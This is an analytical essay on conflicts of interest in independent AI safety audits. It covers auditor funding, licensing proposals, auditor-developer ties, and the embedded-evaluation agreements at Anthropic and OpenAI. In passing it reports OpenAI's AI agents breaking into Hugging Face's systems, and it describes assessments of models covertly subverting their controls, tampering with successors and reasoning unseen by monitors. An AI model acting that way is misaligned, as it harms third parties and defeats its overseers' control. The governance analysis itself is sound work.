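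In the draft, the researchers warn against assuming that the same reforms would work in finance, or even for pollution rules outside India, but J-PAL thinks it reasonable to assume that an adapted version would produce similar results in other audit markets. Quartz's *India cut pollution by not letting the polluters pay to be audited* reports that Nicholas Ryan, one of the researchers, advised that, where feasible, firms should not be allowed to hire their own auditors. He thought this advice was probably less relevant to American environmental authorities, because automated equipment often measures emissions there.

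Some findings of AI audits can be back-checked, as in Gujarat. If an auditor reports that a model scored 12% on a cyberattack test, a second team with access to the same version can rerun the test. A judgement that the head of safety has enough authority is much harder to back-check, because two honest auditors could interview the same people and disagree. The Gujarat package should therefore transfer better to test results and records than to opinions about management.

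The regulator found the study convincing. 3ie, which helped fund the study, reports in *Using evidence to improve pollution regulation in India* that the regulator went on to allocate auditors at random and pay them a predetermined fee.

### When bond issuers began to pay for their ratings

Credit ratings provide evidence on the effect of changing who pays, without the other reforms. A rating agency judges how likely a borrower is to repay a bond, and a better rating lets the borrower pay less interest. Investors paid Standard & Poor's (S&P) for its ratings until July 1974, when S&P began charging the companies that issued the bonds. Its rival Moody's had made the same change four years earlier.

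Jiang, Stanford and Xie (2012), in *Does it matter who pays for bond ratings?*, studied a natural experiment in which Moody's began charging issuers before S&P did. They compared the two agencies' ratings of the same corporate bonds, issued between 1971 and 1978. While only Moody's charged issuers, S&P's ratings were lower. After S&P switched to charging issuers, its ratings rose until they no longer differed from Moody's. A general improvement in the bond market can't explain the change, because Moody's was rating the same bonds throughout.

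Jiang, Stanford and Xie (2011), summarizing the study, put the average rise at a modest 20% or so of a rating category, as if one bond in five had moved up a full category. The rise lowered the issuer's interest rate by roughly 0.1 percentage points, saving the issuer about $51,000 a year in 1974 money. S&P raised its ratings only for bonds that posed a greater conflict of interest, meaning those likely to bring higher fees or those of lower credit quality, whose issuers had more to gain from a better rating.

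*The impact of issuer-pay on corporate bond rating properties* (2014) interprets the same episode in S&P's favour. It argues that a company shares more private information with an agency it has under contract, and that ratings rose partly because the agencies learned good news that outsiders didn't have. The study found that agencies paid by issuers became more accurate and timely predictors of default relative to agencies paid by investors. Their more optimistic ratings also predicted higher future profits.

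The disagreement is hard to resolve because a higher rating is not necessarily wrong. In Gujarat, a second team could check an auditor's reading by measuring the same chimney, but a bond's quality becomes clear only over years. The link between fees and higher ratings looks like favouritism, while the better predictions of default look like better information. S&P's new contracts may have produced both effects. The case for letting developers pay their auditors is stronger if payment gives auditors access to information. But the Illinois Act gives auditors a right to the materials they reasonably need, so an auditor there should be able to see them without being the developer's chosen contractor.

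Later research makes the fee problem look more serious. According to a summary by the Review of Finance, an academic journal, one study found that agencies were most optimistic about whichever type of asset earned them the most money. In 2005 the agencies earned 2.5 times as much from structured finance (packages of loans and similar assets) as from corporate bonds, and by 2009 this had reversed. In terms of the inequality, agencies became more lenient as *L* rose.

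Charging the people who rely on a rating doesn't guarantee accuracy either. Fazeli (2020), in *Conflict of Interests in Investor-paid Credit Ratings*, found that Egan-Jones, an agency paid by investors, tended to upgrade bonds with higher yields. Some investors want to hold high-yield bonds but must set aside more capital if the rating is poor, so they benefit from a generous rating. AI audits could have a similar problem. If a regulator allowed banks to use only models that had passed an audit, a bank that had built its systems around one model would want that model to pass.

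### Where AI auditors get their money

Auditors of AI developers have tried several sources of income, and two of the best-known evaluation organisations have made opposite choices about developer fees.

*Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025) states that Apollo Research generally asks the parties it works for to pay fair market value, at least until the field matures enough for other arrangements. Apollo refuses payment that depends on the outcome, and it accepts only contract payments, not grants or investments, from organisations it evaluates. Charging a market rate guards against the problem seen in Gujarat, where audits were too cheap to do properly. However, none of the published rules stops a disappointed client from hiring a different auditor next time, and that loss of future business is the one that matters most in the inequality.

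In January 2026, Apollo Research (2026) announced that it was changing from a nonprofit project into a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated social mission. It had raised a first round of investment, led by the venture capital firm 50Y, to build products for monitoring AI agents. Its first intended customers are companies at the forefront of developing or using such agents. A developer could therefore buy both an evaluation and a monitoring product from Apollo, and would then have more business to withdraw after an unwelcome finding.

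As precautions, Apollo keeps its product team separate from research and will continue to fund part of its research and governance with philanthropic money. It also reserves board seats for "mission directors", who are independent of the company and its funders and are allowed to put the mission first. They hold one of three seats, and will hold two of six if the board grows as planned. They can object to a decision but can't outvote the other directors.

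Philanthropic money also helped fund Apollo before the change. Open Philanthropy's *Apollo Research General Support* records a recommended grant of $2,178,700, which was not tied to a particular evaluation. General funding like this makes an auditor less financially dependent on any one client.

METR says it takes no compensation for assessing risks from frontier AI, including its reviews of developers' own risk assessments. Its money comes from foundations, individual donors and the UK's AI Security Institute, and it says a small part comes from a technical contract with the European AI Office. With so many donors, no single one is likely to have as much influence over METR as a main client has over an accounting firm.

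METR does accept free access to models and large numbers of free tokens (the units of text for which developers normally charge), which it uses for research and engineering as well as evaluations. The access probably matters more to METR than the money it saves. An organisation that studies the most advanced models can't do its job without them, so a developer can threaten METR's future work by withdrawing access, even if it has never paid METR. In the inequality, *L* would be the value of that access.

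METR has been fairly open about such pressures in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, a pilot assessment in which Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part. METR writes that it set a fairly high bar for contesting the companies' redactions and tried not to invite comparisons between companies. It also sometimes left out an unflattering claim because it was "neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant" to the main assessment. Leaving out weak claims is good practice, and METR stands by its conclusions, but outsiders can't tell whether it would also have left out a flattering claim with equally weak support.

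Donations from developers' staff are a less clear-cut case. According to METR's *Why donate?*, it cannot accept gifts made by employees of frontier AI companies or at their direction. In a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, METR's founder, Elizabeth Barnes, described a looser rule. METR was open to gifts from individual employees, but not senior decision-makers, as long as these gifts made up less than half of its funding. She cited this, along with the free access, as an example of METR's conflicting incentives.

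AVERI, Brundage's institute, does take money from such employees. The Decoder's *Former OpenAI policy chief launches institute for independent AI safety audits* reports that AVERI was aiming to raise $13 million to support 14 staff. Brundage presented the employees' gifts as a sign that insiders want more accountability. He may well be right, since an engineer worried about her employer's safety practices has a reason to pay for outside scrutiny. AVERI promotes audits and helps design them but doesn't sell them, so its funding is more likely to influence the field's standards than findings about any one company.

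Relying on philanthropy can also limit an auditor's hiring and may narrow what it audits. Barnes wrote that fundraising constrains METR's hiring to some degree, especially as AI companies offer rapidly rising salaries. A donor who cares most about the risk of losing control of advanced AI will tend to pay for audits of that risk, while an audit of whether a hiring model marks down older applicants may go unfunded.

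Governments can pay for audits without hoping to win a developer's business, but public funding is still a small part of this market. A government could also have its own reasons for leniency, for example if it wanted a domestic developer to succeed or already used that developer's models.

Insurers could also require audits, though this is mostly a future possibility. Brundage told Fortune, in an interview that The Decoder quotes, that insurers might require an independent evaluation before covering businesses that depend heavily on AI. Those that insure the developers could demand audits too. An insurer that would have to pay for an accident has good reason to want an accurate estimate of the risk. But because it pays only for the losses it covers, it would care much less about a catastrophe that far exceeded the policy limit. It would also have to choose the auditor itself, because if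 it accepted a certificate from any auditor, the developer could shop around for a favorable one.

### A common fund for audits

*A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* (Koivula and Tlaie, 2025) proposes something closer to the Gujarat model. Leading developers would pay into an AI Assessment Fund, which would select and pay the assessors. Each company might contribute 0.05% of its capital spending on general-purpose AI, or roughly $10 million to $50 million at the spending levels of the time. That is in the same range as the average audit fees of large American companies. Even $10 million would pay for several audits at Brundage and colleagues' second assurance level.

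Their precedent comes from Germany, where more than 20 entrepreneurs founded an association to inspect and insure boilers after a steam boiler exploded at a brewery in 1865, killing one person and injuring several. The association grew into the TÜV organisations, which now inspect products ranging from cars to medical devices. The comparison is somewhat too favourable to AI developers, because a factory owner whose boiler exploded lost his own building, while many of the harms from an AI model would fall on people with no connection to its developer.

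An independent nonprofit would run the fund, with advice from industry and civil society. Assessors would have to meet eligibility criteria and rotate between companies after a set period. They would have a protected channel for reporting interference, and companies that retaliated would face sanctions. The proposal allows long partnerships, within limits, because assessors work faster when they know a company well.

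The fund would meet the main requirement by removing the developer's control over an assessor's next contract. But Koivula and Tlaie want the Frontier Model Forum, the developers' own industry body, to get the fund started, and they don't say that contributions would be compulsory. If several large contributors disliked the fund's assessors, they could threaten to stop paying, which would put pressure on the managers who choose the assessors. A compulsory levy would be much safer.

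The proposal also lacks random back-checks. It mentions the "four-eyes principle", under which a second person reviews the work, but a colleague reading a draft report is unlikely to discover that the test was never run properly. Rotating audit firms is a weak substitute. Gujarat limited firms to three years at a plant, but the false reports continued, presumably because the plant also chose the next firm.

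### Should developers choose among licensed auditors?

A rival proposal keeps the market for audits but has the government license the auditors. Gillian Hadfield of Johns Hopkins University and Jack Clark of Anthropic proposed a version in 2023 and have since updated it. Andrew Freedman, who heads the nonprofit Fathom, has argued for a similar scheme. The policy analyst Keller Scholl describes both and argues against them in *Don’t let independent AI audits provide a false sense of safety*.

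The government would set outcome-based safety standards and then license independent verification organisations (IVOs), which California's SB 813 has adopted in its own form. A developer that chose to join would need certification from a licensed IVO and would get partial protection from certain lawsuits in return. An IVO could lose its licence if its clients failed to meet the government's standards. In Hadfield and Clark's version, an IVO could also impose meaningful penalties on developers. In Fathom's version, according to Scholl, it could only withhold certification, and would lose income by doing so.

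Freedman, a supporter, wants to separate factual questions, such as whether a model meets a standard, from the political choice of what the standard should be. The licensed organisations would answer the factual questions at some distance from politics. Supporters also argue that competition would encourage these organisations to invent better ways to measure safety. This argument has some force, because the methods are immature and a single official inspectorate might stick with poor ones for years.

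Scholl replies that developers won't pay extra for a stricter auditor and will want one that is quick and cheap and applies the minimum standard. His main example is the 2008 financial crisis. Before the crisis, banks paid government-certified rating agencies to rate packages of loans, and if one agency refused to give the top rating, the bank could go to a more compliant competitor. The 2012 draft on Gujarat cites an International Monetary Fund figure that 80% of the collateralised debt obligations (one type of loan package) given S&P's top rating between 2005 and 2007 had fallen below investment grade by mid-2009.

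He also doubts that the penalties would be large enough. The accountants of FTX, the cryptocurrency exchange that collapsed in 2022, paid a fine of $745,000. In the invented example at the start of this section, a fine of that size would not deter an auditor even if exposure were certain, because an honest report would cost it $1 million on average. Damage to an auditor's reputation can make the penalty much larger. Enron's auditor, Arthur Andersen, lost its customers after failing to stop the energy company's fraud. But Scholl argues that governments have since avoided destroying large accounting firms because so few are left.

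The threat of losing a licence works only if the regulator checks the auditors' work. Supporters could argue that an IVO would have its whole business at stake, since it can't operate without a licence. But Gujarat's auditors also needed certification, and 29% of their reports under the old system were falsely clean. The regulator there rarely checked their work seriously.

Judging auditors by outcomes is also hard when the outcome is a rare disaster. Suppose a lenient auditor doubles its client's yearly chance of a catastrophe from 1% to 2%. The client would still be more likely than not to go 30 years without one, and the auditor would keep its licence all that time. The regulator would need to look for smaller failures or repeat some of the audits itself.

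Scholl is less convincing on remedies. He says that random assignment, which was suggested for rating agencies, would destroy the competition that is supposed to drive innovation among IVOs. It would end competition for the developer's approval, but auditors could still compete on accuracy. In Gujarat, a lottery decided where auditors worked, and in the second year they earned more for accurate readings. A regulator could go further by giving more audits to the firms whose findings held up best in back-checks, while still using a lottery to decide which developer each firm examined.

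## Ties between auditors and developers other than fees

An auditor could own shares in the developer it audits, or hope to work there one day. Assigning auditors to developers by lottery would give auditors less reason to please prospective clients, but these other ties could remain. Anyone vetting an auditor should check for six ties besides the fee.

| Tie | What to ask | How to limit it |
|---|---|---|
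| Equity | Do the auditor, its staff, their families or its main donors own shares in the developer or a rival? Does either company own part of the auditor? | Sell the shares or leave the audit |
| Past and hoped-for jobs | Who on the team has worked for the developer, when, and on what? Is anyone discussing a job there? | Keep people away from their own old work; bar job moves for a set period |
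| Other services | What else does the auditor sell to the developer, or hope to sell? | Ban these sales, or cap them and publish the amounts |
| Continued access | What could the developer grant or refuse after it has read the report? | Agree on later access before the work starts |
| Long acquaintance | Who on the team has friends, housemates or old colleagues among the people under audit? | Rotate individuals; keep close friends off the team |
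| Shared professional outlook | Who on the team would have chosen different tests from the developer's own staff? | Add people from other fields before settling the scope |

### How a tie affects an honest auditor

An auditor with one of these ties can be too lenient without lying, because AI audits involve many judgment calls. Suppose a model scores 18% on a cyberattack test with a threshold of 20%. The auditor can accept the score or spend another week checking whether better instructions would raise it. An auditor who doesn't want to find a problem will more easily believe that the extra week isn't worthwhile.

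Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman (2010), in *Conflict of Interest and the Intrusion of Bias*, tested whether people believe their own biased judgements. Participants acted as auditors for the buyer or the seller of a company and estimated what it was worth. Their public estimates favoured the side they were acting for, and so did their private estimates, even though they were offered rewards for making the private ones accurate. The rewards gave participants good reason to drop any deliberate bias in private, so they had probably come to believe their biased estimates.

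Because this was an experiment, it is good evidence that working for one side caused the bias, but weaker evidence of how large the effect is among professional auditors, who have training and a reputation to protect.

Fines and back-checks deter auditors who know they are softening a finding. They are less likely to deter an auditor who believes the softer version, because she doesn't expect a back-check to prove her wrong. Disclosing the tie lets readers be more sceptical, but they can't tell how far to discount the finding, so it is safer to remove the tie where possible.

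### Equity

Equity is usually the simplest tie to remove. If an auditor holds $400,000 of a developer's shares and a damaging report would cut the share price by 5%, she stands to lose $20,000. Few people would falsify a report to avoid that loss, but it could influence a close judgment. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) states that evaluators "shouldn't hold equity in the company they're evaluating".

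That rule doesn't cover the reverse case, in which a developer owns part of an evaluator. According to SVDaily's *Goodfire Lands $50 Million Series A* (2025), Anthropic has invested in Goodfire, a company that studies the inner workings of AI models. The technology news outlet The Information put the investment at $1 million, according to a Chinese summary of its reporting, IT之家's *OpenAI 与 Goodfire 达成 AI 安全合作*. In November 2026 OpenAI named Goodfire one of its first four embedded assessors, so a company Anthropic has invested in will examine the models of Anthropic's rival.

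A stake of that size is unlikely to affect Goodfire's findings. A larger one could make an assessor too harsh, which would mislead readers just as leniency would. If the stake counts as a financial interest, the Illinois law would stop Anthropic, but not OpenAI, from hiring Goodfire as its auditor.

Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, finds gaps in AEF-1, the evaluators' voluntary standard. On his reading, AEF-1 requires evaluators to disclose that a competitor owns part of them, but doesn't expressly bar a competitor from controlling them. Their donors can also have undisclosed stakes in AI companies. He gives a hypothetical example of an evaluator who co-founds a developer, gives his shares to his sister and leaves to start an evaluation organisation. His father, who invested in the developer at his request, funds the new organisation through a charity.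 The evaluator no longer owns shares, but his family could lose money if he wrote an unfavourable report on the developer.

The story is a caricature, but its point about donors is serious. A nonprofit that refuses developers' fees, as METR does, has to rely on donors instead, so anyone vetting it should ask what its largest donors own.

### Past and hoped-for jobs

Elizabeth Barnes of METR used to work at OpenAI and DeepMind, according to Business Standard's *What is METR, the US-based nonprofit evaluating frontier AI systems?*. Goodfire also recruited from both companies. Former employees know which records to ask for and which tests their old colleagues privately distrust. But they may accept an explanation too quickly because they used to give it themselves. California's rule against assigning people to examine their own recent work should prevent the worst cases of this.

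Auditors who used to work for a developer may also be bound by agreements they signed when they left. The programmer Simon Willison (2024) quoted an account of an OpenAI exit agreement that barred departing staff from ever criticising the company. Anyone who refused to sign, or who broke the agreement, could lose shares they had already earned, probably worth millions of dollars. OpenAI dropped these terms after a public outcry, but an auditor with a similar agreement with another developer couldn't write freely about that developer.

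An auditor's hope of working for the developer is harder to spot because the developer need not offer anything. A young auditor may see the people she interviews as future employers and want to seem constructive. Brundage and colleagues recommend cooling-off periods for moves in both directions between developers and auditors. These reduce the temptation but don't remove it, because a job that paid $300,000 a year more than auditing would still be worth a 12-month wait.

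According to Bak-Coleman, AEF-1's check on employment misses recent jobs, past consulting and pending job offers. OpenAI's protocols for embedded assessors, published on 16 November 2026 in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, include a section on conflict disclosures and cooling-off periods. The value of any cooling-off rule depends on how long it lasts, whom it covers, and whether it is meant to protect the audit or the developer's secrets, since those aims can conflict.

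Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* reports that Anthropic and OpenAI worried that embedded evaluators might take secrets to rivals. One measure under discussion would stop these evaluators from working at two developers at the same time. That might prevent leaks, but an evaluator who can study only one developer at a time has more to lose by annoying it.

### Other services and takeover offers

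An auditor that sells a developer other services, as Apollo Research may do, has more business to lose and can end up judging its own work. For example, if the developer uses the auditor's software to catch misbehaving models, reporting that the software misses a third of cases would be bad publicity for the auditor's product.

Goodfire's researchers will use the company's platform to monitor OpenAI's training runs and help correct unwanted behaviour, and their main audience will be OpenAI's researchers. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter about AI, thinks this looks a lot like contract work. That seems fair, because Goodfire is mostly lending expertise rather than checking OpenAI's claims for outsiders, although it plans to publish some of what it learns and its help may well make the models safer.

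OpenAI had also considered buying Goodfire. According to IT之家's summary of a report by The Information on 17 November 2026, OpenAI approached Goodfire several times over the summer, while investigating its own safety incidents. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, took part in the discussions. A senior executive proposed a purchase for more than $5 billion, or some other commercial arrangement. The price was over four times the $1.25 billion valuation Goodfire had announced in February. The companies didn't agree on a sale, and Goodfire's managers thought it could be worth more in the long run if it stayed independent and sold its technology to several developers.

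Goodfire's decision is some evidence that it won't simply do what OpenAI wants. But its managers wanted commercial independence, which would leave it with several developers as customers. Its owners also know roughly what OpenAI might pay, and a hostile report could discourage a future bid. A sensible rule would forbid takeover talks during an assessment and for some time afterwards. It would also require the assessor to disclose any earlier talks in its report, so that readers don't have to learn about them from unnamed sources in the press.

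The security auditor Trail of Bits may be another case like Goodfire. Protos' *OpenAI eyes security firm purchase amid office bugging scandal* relays another report by The Information, that OpenAI was in talks to buy the firm. The two companies had worked together on a security project, and in 2023 Trail of Bits audited World, a cryptocurrency project that Altman co-founded. The report gives no evidence that a possible sale influenced that audit. But if developers buy the specialist firms, outsiders will have fewer auditors to choose from.

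### Dependence on further access

Evaluators that take no fees, such as METR, still need access, and developers can grant it in stages. According to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, Anthropic is developing three tiers of access. METR is in the highest tier, and SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, is in the lowest, where evaluators investigate narrow questions and need approval to publish.

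SecureBio is reviewing Anthropic's assessment of chemical and biological weapons risks. Anthropic said that after this review it would consider giving SecureBio more access and more freedom to publish. Starting cautiously with a new evaluator is reasonable, but it means SecureBio must judge Anthropic's work while Anthropic is deciding whether to grant that access and freedom.

Transluce, a nonprofit research lab that is also one of OpenAI's four assessors, is in a similar position. *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* states that Transluce takes no payment for the six-week pilot, although OpenAI covers computing costs and supplies devices and a workspace. The two organisations plan a larger assessment in early 2027 but haven't finalised the details. Transluce therefore has a reason to soften its criticisms, or not to press for a document that OpenAI is reluctant to share.

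As a precaution, Transluce will publish what access it requested and what OpenAI refused. This should discourage unreasonable refusals, though it can't reveal requests Transluce decided not to make. Settling the terms of the second assessment before OpenAI sees the first report would address the problem more directly.

OpenAI must also approve the staff Transluce sends, and can screen them for conflicts of interest. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that OpenAI has this power over the assessors' teams in many cases. A developer has much less reason to reject an engineer who hopes to work for it than one whose husband works for a rival, so somebody else should check for ties to the developer.

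Brundage and colleagues propose an "auditor of auditors", a nonprofit modelled on the board that oversees accounting firms in the United States. The government would approve the nonprofit's standards, and the nonprofit could revoke an auditor's accreditation.

### Long acquaintance and shared outlook

METR has disclosed that some of its staff have "strong social ties to employees of AI companies" and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of the companies' staff. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that METR would probably fail the independence rules for accountants. For example, an accountant who had lived with or dated the people under audit would generally count as conflicted. Gyges concludes that METR can't meaningfully check Anthropic, partly for this reason and partly because METR is short of staff and Anthropic can revoke its authority.

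The friendships alone don't justify that conclusion, because METR could keep people with close ties off the Anthropic team. But the disclosure describes METR's staff in general, so readers also need to know whether the six METR employees now working inside Anthropic have friends among the people whose work they assess.

Evidence on how auditors' familiarity with a company affects their findings comes from factory audits. *Monitoring Global Supply Chains* (Short, Toffel and Hugill, 2016) analysed nearly 17,000 audits of supplier factories. Auditors reported fewer violations when a member of the team had audited the factory before. They also reported fewer when the team had less training or experience, or when all its members were men.

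These are correlations, because nobody assigned the teams at random. Companies may have sent their best-trained auditors to the factories they trusted least, and those auditors would have recorded more violations even if their training made no difference. The study also had no equivalent of Gujarat's back-checks, so it can't show how many of the unreported violations were real. Still, the result for returning auditors fits what we would expect if auditors gave the benefit of the doubt to managers who had been helpful last time.

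Knowing people at the company can also help an auditor, because they may mention problems that official documents leave out. OpenAI fired three safety researchers in 2026 after suspecting them of leaking details of its model designs to an outside safety researcher. According to The Wall Street Journal's *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, OpenAI said they had broken clear policies on sensitive information. The researchers dispute this and worry that OpenAI will use the firings as an excuse to close a channel to outside oversight. Private interviews, with protection for staff who speak candidly, would give auditors some of this information without relying on friendship or secret messages.

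Auditors can share a developer's outlook without knowing anyone there. People who trained in the same field read the same papers and tend to worry about the same failures. An auditor with training similar to that of the developer's staff may repeat their tests competently but not think to check for other problems, such as age bias in hiring.

Disclosure helps less with this tie because people rarely know what they have overlooked. An auditor could instead list the risks it plans to leave out and invite specialists from other fields to object before the work starts.

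### Does expertise outweigh the ties?

Many people who know how to test frontier models learned to do so at a developer. Barnes worries that the number of capable evaluators is growing too slowly, according to Business Standard. A rule excluding everyone who used to work at a developer or has a close friend at one would make the shortage worse.

The usual defence of hiring former insiders is that their expertise matters more than their ties. This can be true, because an auditor must find a fault before reporting it. The figures below are invented.

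| Who does the audit | Chance of finding a fault | Chance of reporting it once found | Chance that the fault reaches the report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Former insider | 60% | 80% | 48% |
| Outsider with less expertise | 30% | 95% | 29% |
| Former insider searches, outsider decides what to report | 60% | 95% | 57% |

In the table, the former insider does better than the outsider despite being more lenient, and would continue to do so as long as they reported at least about 48% of the faults they found. Under Gujarat's old system, auditors reported only about 12% of particulate violations. If the insider reported faults at that rate, only 7% of all faults would reach the report, and the less expert outsider would be far more useful. Expertise can therefore make up for a modest bias, but not for one as large as Gujarat's.

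The calculation also gives all faults equal weight, although an audit adds most by reporting those the developer has missed. A former insider is probably best at finding the faults that the developer's own staff know how to look for. An outsider who finds fewer faults overall may find more of those the developer has missed.

Dividing the work, as in the last row, keeps most of the expertise and weakens the tie. Brundage and colleagues suggest subcontracting and consortia to bring in missing expertise, and either could divide the work this way. The lead auditor would need enough technical knowledge to notice when a specialist was explaining a problem away, and could not have the same ties as the specialist.

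Auditors can also have expertise without knowing the people they audit. In the factory study, better-trained auditors reported more violations, while auditors who had visited the same factory before reported fewer. A former OpenAI engineer could use most of her skills in an audit of Google DeepMind, where she might have fewer friends and no past work of her own to defend. She would still have to sell any OpenAI shares, and Google DeepMind might reasonably worry about showing its secrets to a rival's former employee.

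## Terms on scope, access and publication

Before an audit begins, the auditor and the developer agree on what the auditor may examine, whom it may talk to and what it may publish. These terms can keep a fault out of the report even if the auditor is expert and has no ties to the developer. In the invented example comparing insiders with outsiders, the best team found and reported 57% of a developer's faults. If its agreement covered only models and practices containing half of the faults, the team would report about 29% of all the faults. If the developer then redacted one in five of the reported faults, the public would learn of about 23%.

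In autumn 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI both agreed to let outside evaluators work inside the company, but on very different terms.

### How the agreements came about

In July 2026, OpenAI's AI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The attack alarmed people well beyond the industry. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed in a September essay that developers bring outside evaluators into their offices. On 12 September, Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would give independent evaluators "employee-like access".

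Turning the pledges into contracts was harder. In mid-October, Reuters reported that both companies had sought significant control over what evaluators could publish because they feared leaks of trade secrets. In a follow-up report carried by CNA, a person familiar with the talks told Reuters that Anthropic had recently become more open. Another person said the main sticking point was that an evaluator may need a company's most valuable secrets to judge a risk.

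In October, METR asked developers to allow private interviews with staff, publish assessments promptly and be open about redactions and limits on access. According to Mother Jones, METR also wanted evaluators of unreleased models to have roughly the same access as an employee who studies similar questions, including access to the training code. Anthropic announced its agreement with METR on 15 October, the day after METR asked for private interviews.

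OpenAI took another month. Around this time it fired the three safety researchers it suspected of leaks, who dispute that they broke its policies. According to Zvi, who quotes one of them, Mikita Balesni, all three had worked closely on METR's investigation of the Hugging Face attack. In the week of the departure, Balesni saw outside auditors negotiating with OpenAI over small improvements in access, even though Altman had already promised employee-like access. Balesni asked colleagues, "Why are we having these conversations at all?", and nobody had a good answer.

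Koch (2026) argues in *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves* that the firings at OpenAI show the danger of leaving AI companies to oversee themselves. Outsiders can't tell whose account of the firings is right, and a company can reasonably discipline staff who share its model designs with outsiders without permission. Whichever account is right, OpenAI's remaining staff now have a reason to be careful about what they tell an assessor.

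OpenAI announced its four agreements on 16 November. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that OpenAI linked them to its commitments under the White House Accord. Zvi noticed that OpenAI didn't mention Altman's earlier, stronger pledge and suspects the company is backing away from it.

### What each agreement allows

The table compares the agreements with METR's October proposals. Reinforcement learning is training in which a model tries tasks and gets rewards for success. Attesting to something means formally confirming it.

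| Auditor and developer | Scope | Duration | Interviews | Redaction | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Anthropic's risks, incidents and safety practices | No end date reported | Staff may talk to METR as they would to a colleague, except on three subjects | Anthropic may require it in narrow, predefined categories; METR may object publicly | Anthropic has no veto |
| SecureBio at Anthropic | One chapter of a risk report, on chemical and biological weapons | Not reported | Not reported | Not reported | Only with Anthropic's approval |
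| METR at OpenAI | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run; a second assessment, of monitoring, is not final | Not reported | Not reported | Not reported | Detailed terms not reported |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Whether models covertly work against their developer, and whether OpenAI would notice | Four months | Only staff whom OpenAI approves; Apollo may suggest names | OpenAI may request it for confidential material, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable | Two public reports; nothing learnt from staff unless OpenAI attests to it or Apollo establishes it independently |
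| Transluce at OpenAI | Quality and coverage of OpenAI's own alignment tests | Six weeks from early December | Only researchers whom OpenAI approves | OpenAI may request it for intellectual property and other non-public information | Transluce controls the text, but may not publish results on internal-only models |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | Monitoring training runs and correcting unwanted behaviour | Not reported | Not reported | Not reported | Mainly for OpenAI's researchers, with some public findings |
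| METR's October proposals | A broad survey of misaligned behaviour, with access like an employee's | Not reported | Private | Disclosed to readers | Prompt |

### Who sets the questions

OpenAI and its assessors agreed on the questions in advance. All four assessments concern alignment, meaning whether models do what their developers intend, and the safeguards that should catch them if they don't. Zvi points out that none of the four checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments, as a compliance review would. OpenAI could therefore skip a test it promised in its safety framework and still get four clean reports.

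METR's assignment at OpenAI is narrow, but within it METR can set its own priorities for the chosen training run and change its searches as it learns more. METR had also asked to study internal incidents, using Hugging Face as its example, and OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that the agreed scope was smaller than METR had proposed. At Anthropic, METR can report on the company's practices as well as its models, so a broken promise would fall within its scope.

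Apollo Research is to assess four claims, each worded in OpenAI's favour: that training did not encourage models to subvert their controls, that strong tests do not bring out subversion, that models have not attempted it while OpenAI's staff were using them, and that OpenAI could detect reasoning about it. Apollo's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) defines subversion to include a model's attempts to undermine the alignment or control of its successors.

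Some of these claims are much easier to refute than to support. One recorded attempt at subversion would refute the third claim, but if Apollo examined a single month of internal use and found nothing, it would have shown only that OpenAI's records for that month contained no visible attempt. UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*, which relays a TechCrunch report, describes Apollo's access as limited to agreed claims and to particular models and periods.

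By December, Apollo was complaining that the scope was too narrow. Its head of research, Alex Meinke, said OpenAI treated the assignment as covering "one part of one model's training", according to EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026). If OpenAI keeps to that scope, Apollo will have little evidence on how models behave in internal use. Researchers at Nightingale, an AI safety research group, warned that Apollo might not reach a definitive result. EconoTimes is a minor outlet, and its article includes no reply from OpenAI to Meinke. OpenAI may also plan to open more records for the second stage of the assessment.

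### Which models and records are open

Outside evaluators used to get the final version of a model shortly before its release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that such tests could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, because the problem arose much earlier in development. A misaligned model could also do damage while only the developer's staff are using it, for instance by tampering with the training of its successor. And many risks depend on the developer's procedures, such as whether its monitors cover every copy of the model, and evaluators can't learn about those procedures by questioning the finished model.

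OpenAI's terms partly address these objections. Apollo can query checkpoints, saved copies of a model from different stages of training. It also gets code, data and training records, including the reasoning models wrote as they worked and the rewards they received. Transluce can also read raw reasoning and run some of its own tests.

The terms also let OpenAI withhold material from Apollo if sharing it would be technically infeasible, pose a security risk or expose intellectual property. OpenAI agreed not to withhold anything just because it could look bad. This promise is useful but hard to enforce, because an embarrassing training record will often also contain a trade secret, and Apollo would have to work out why OpenAI had withheld a document Apollo had never seen.

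METR's access at Anthropic is much broader. Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) reports that the six METR staff have company laptops, office space and internal tools comparable to those of Anthropic's own risk assessors. They have no access to customer data, communications protected by attorney-client privilege, or details of model architecture (the design of the model's neural network).

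Excluding architecture could matter for safety. Companies monitor models partly by reading their written reasoning, so a design that let a model do more of its reasoning without writing it down would make the model harder to monitor. METR might detect the effect in its tests but would have trouble explaining the cause.

### Which staff may talk

OpenAI chooses which of its employees Apollo may talk to. If someone who isn't on the approved list contacts Apollo, Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to people who aren't on the list.

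This process may work well enough when Apollo wants a technical explanation, but it works badly for an employee who wants to report a problem without her managers finding out. OpenAI would learn that she had approached the assessors before she could tell them anything. METR's proposal for private interviews would protect her better, as long as the developer didn't record who attended.

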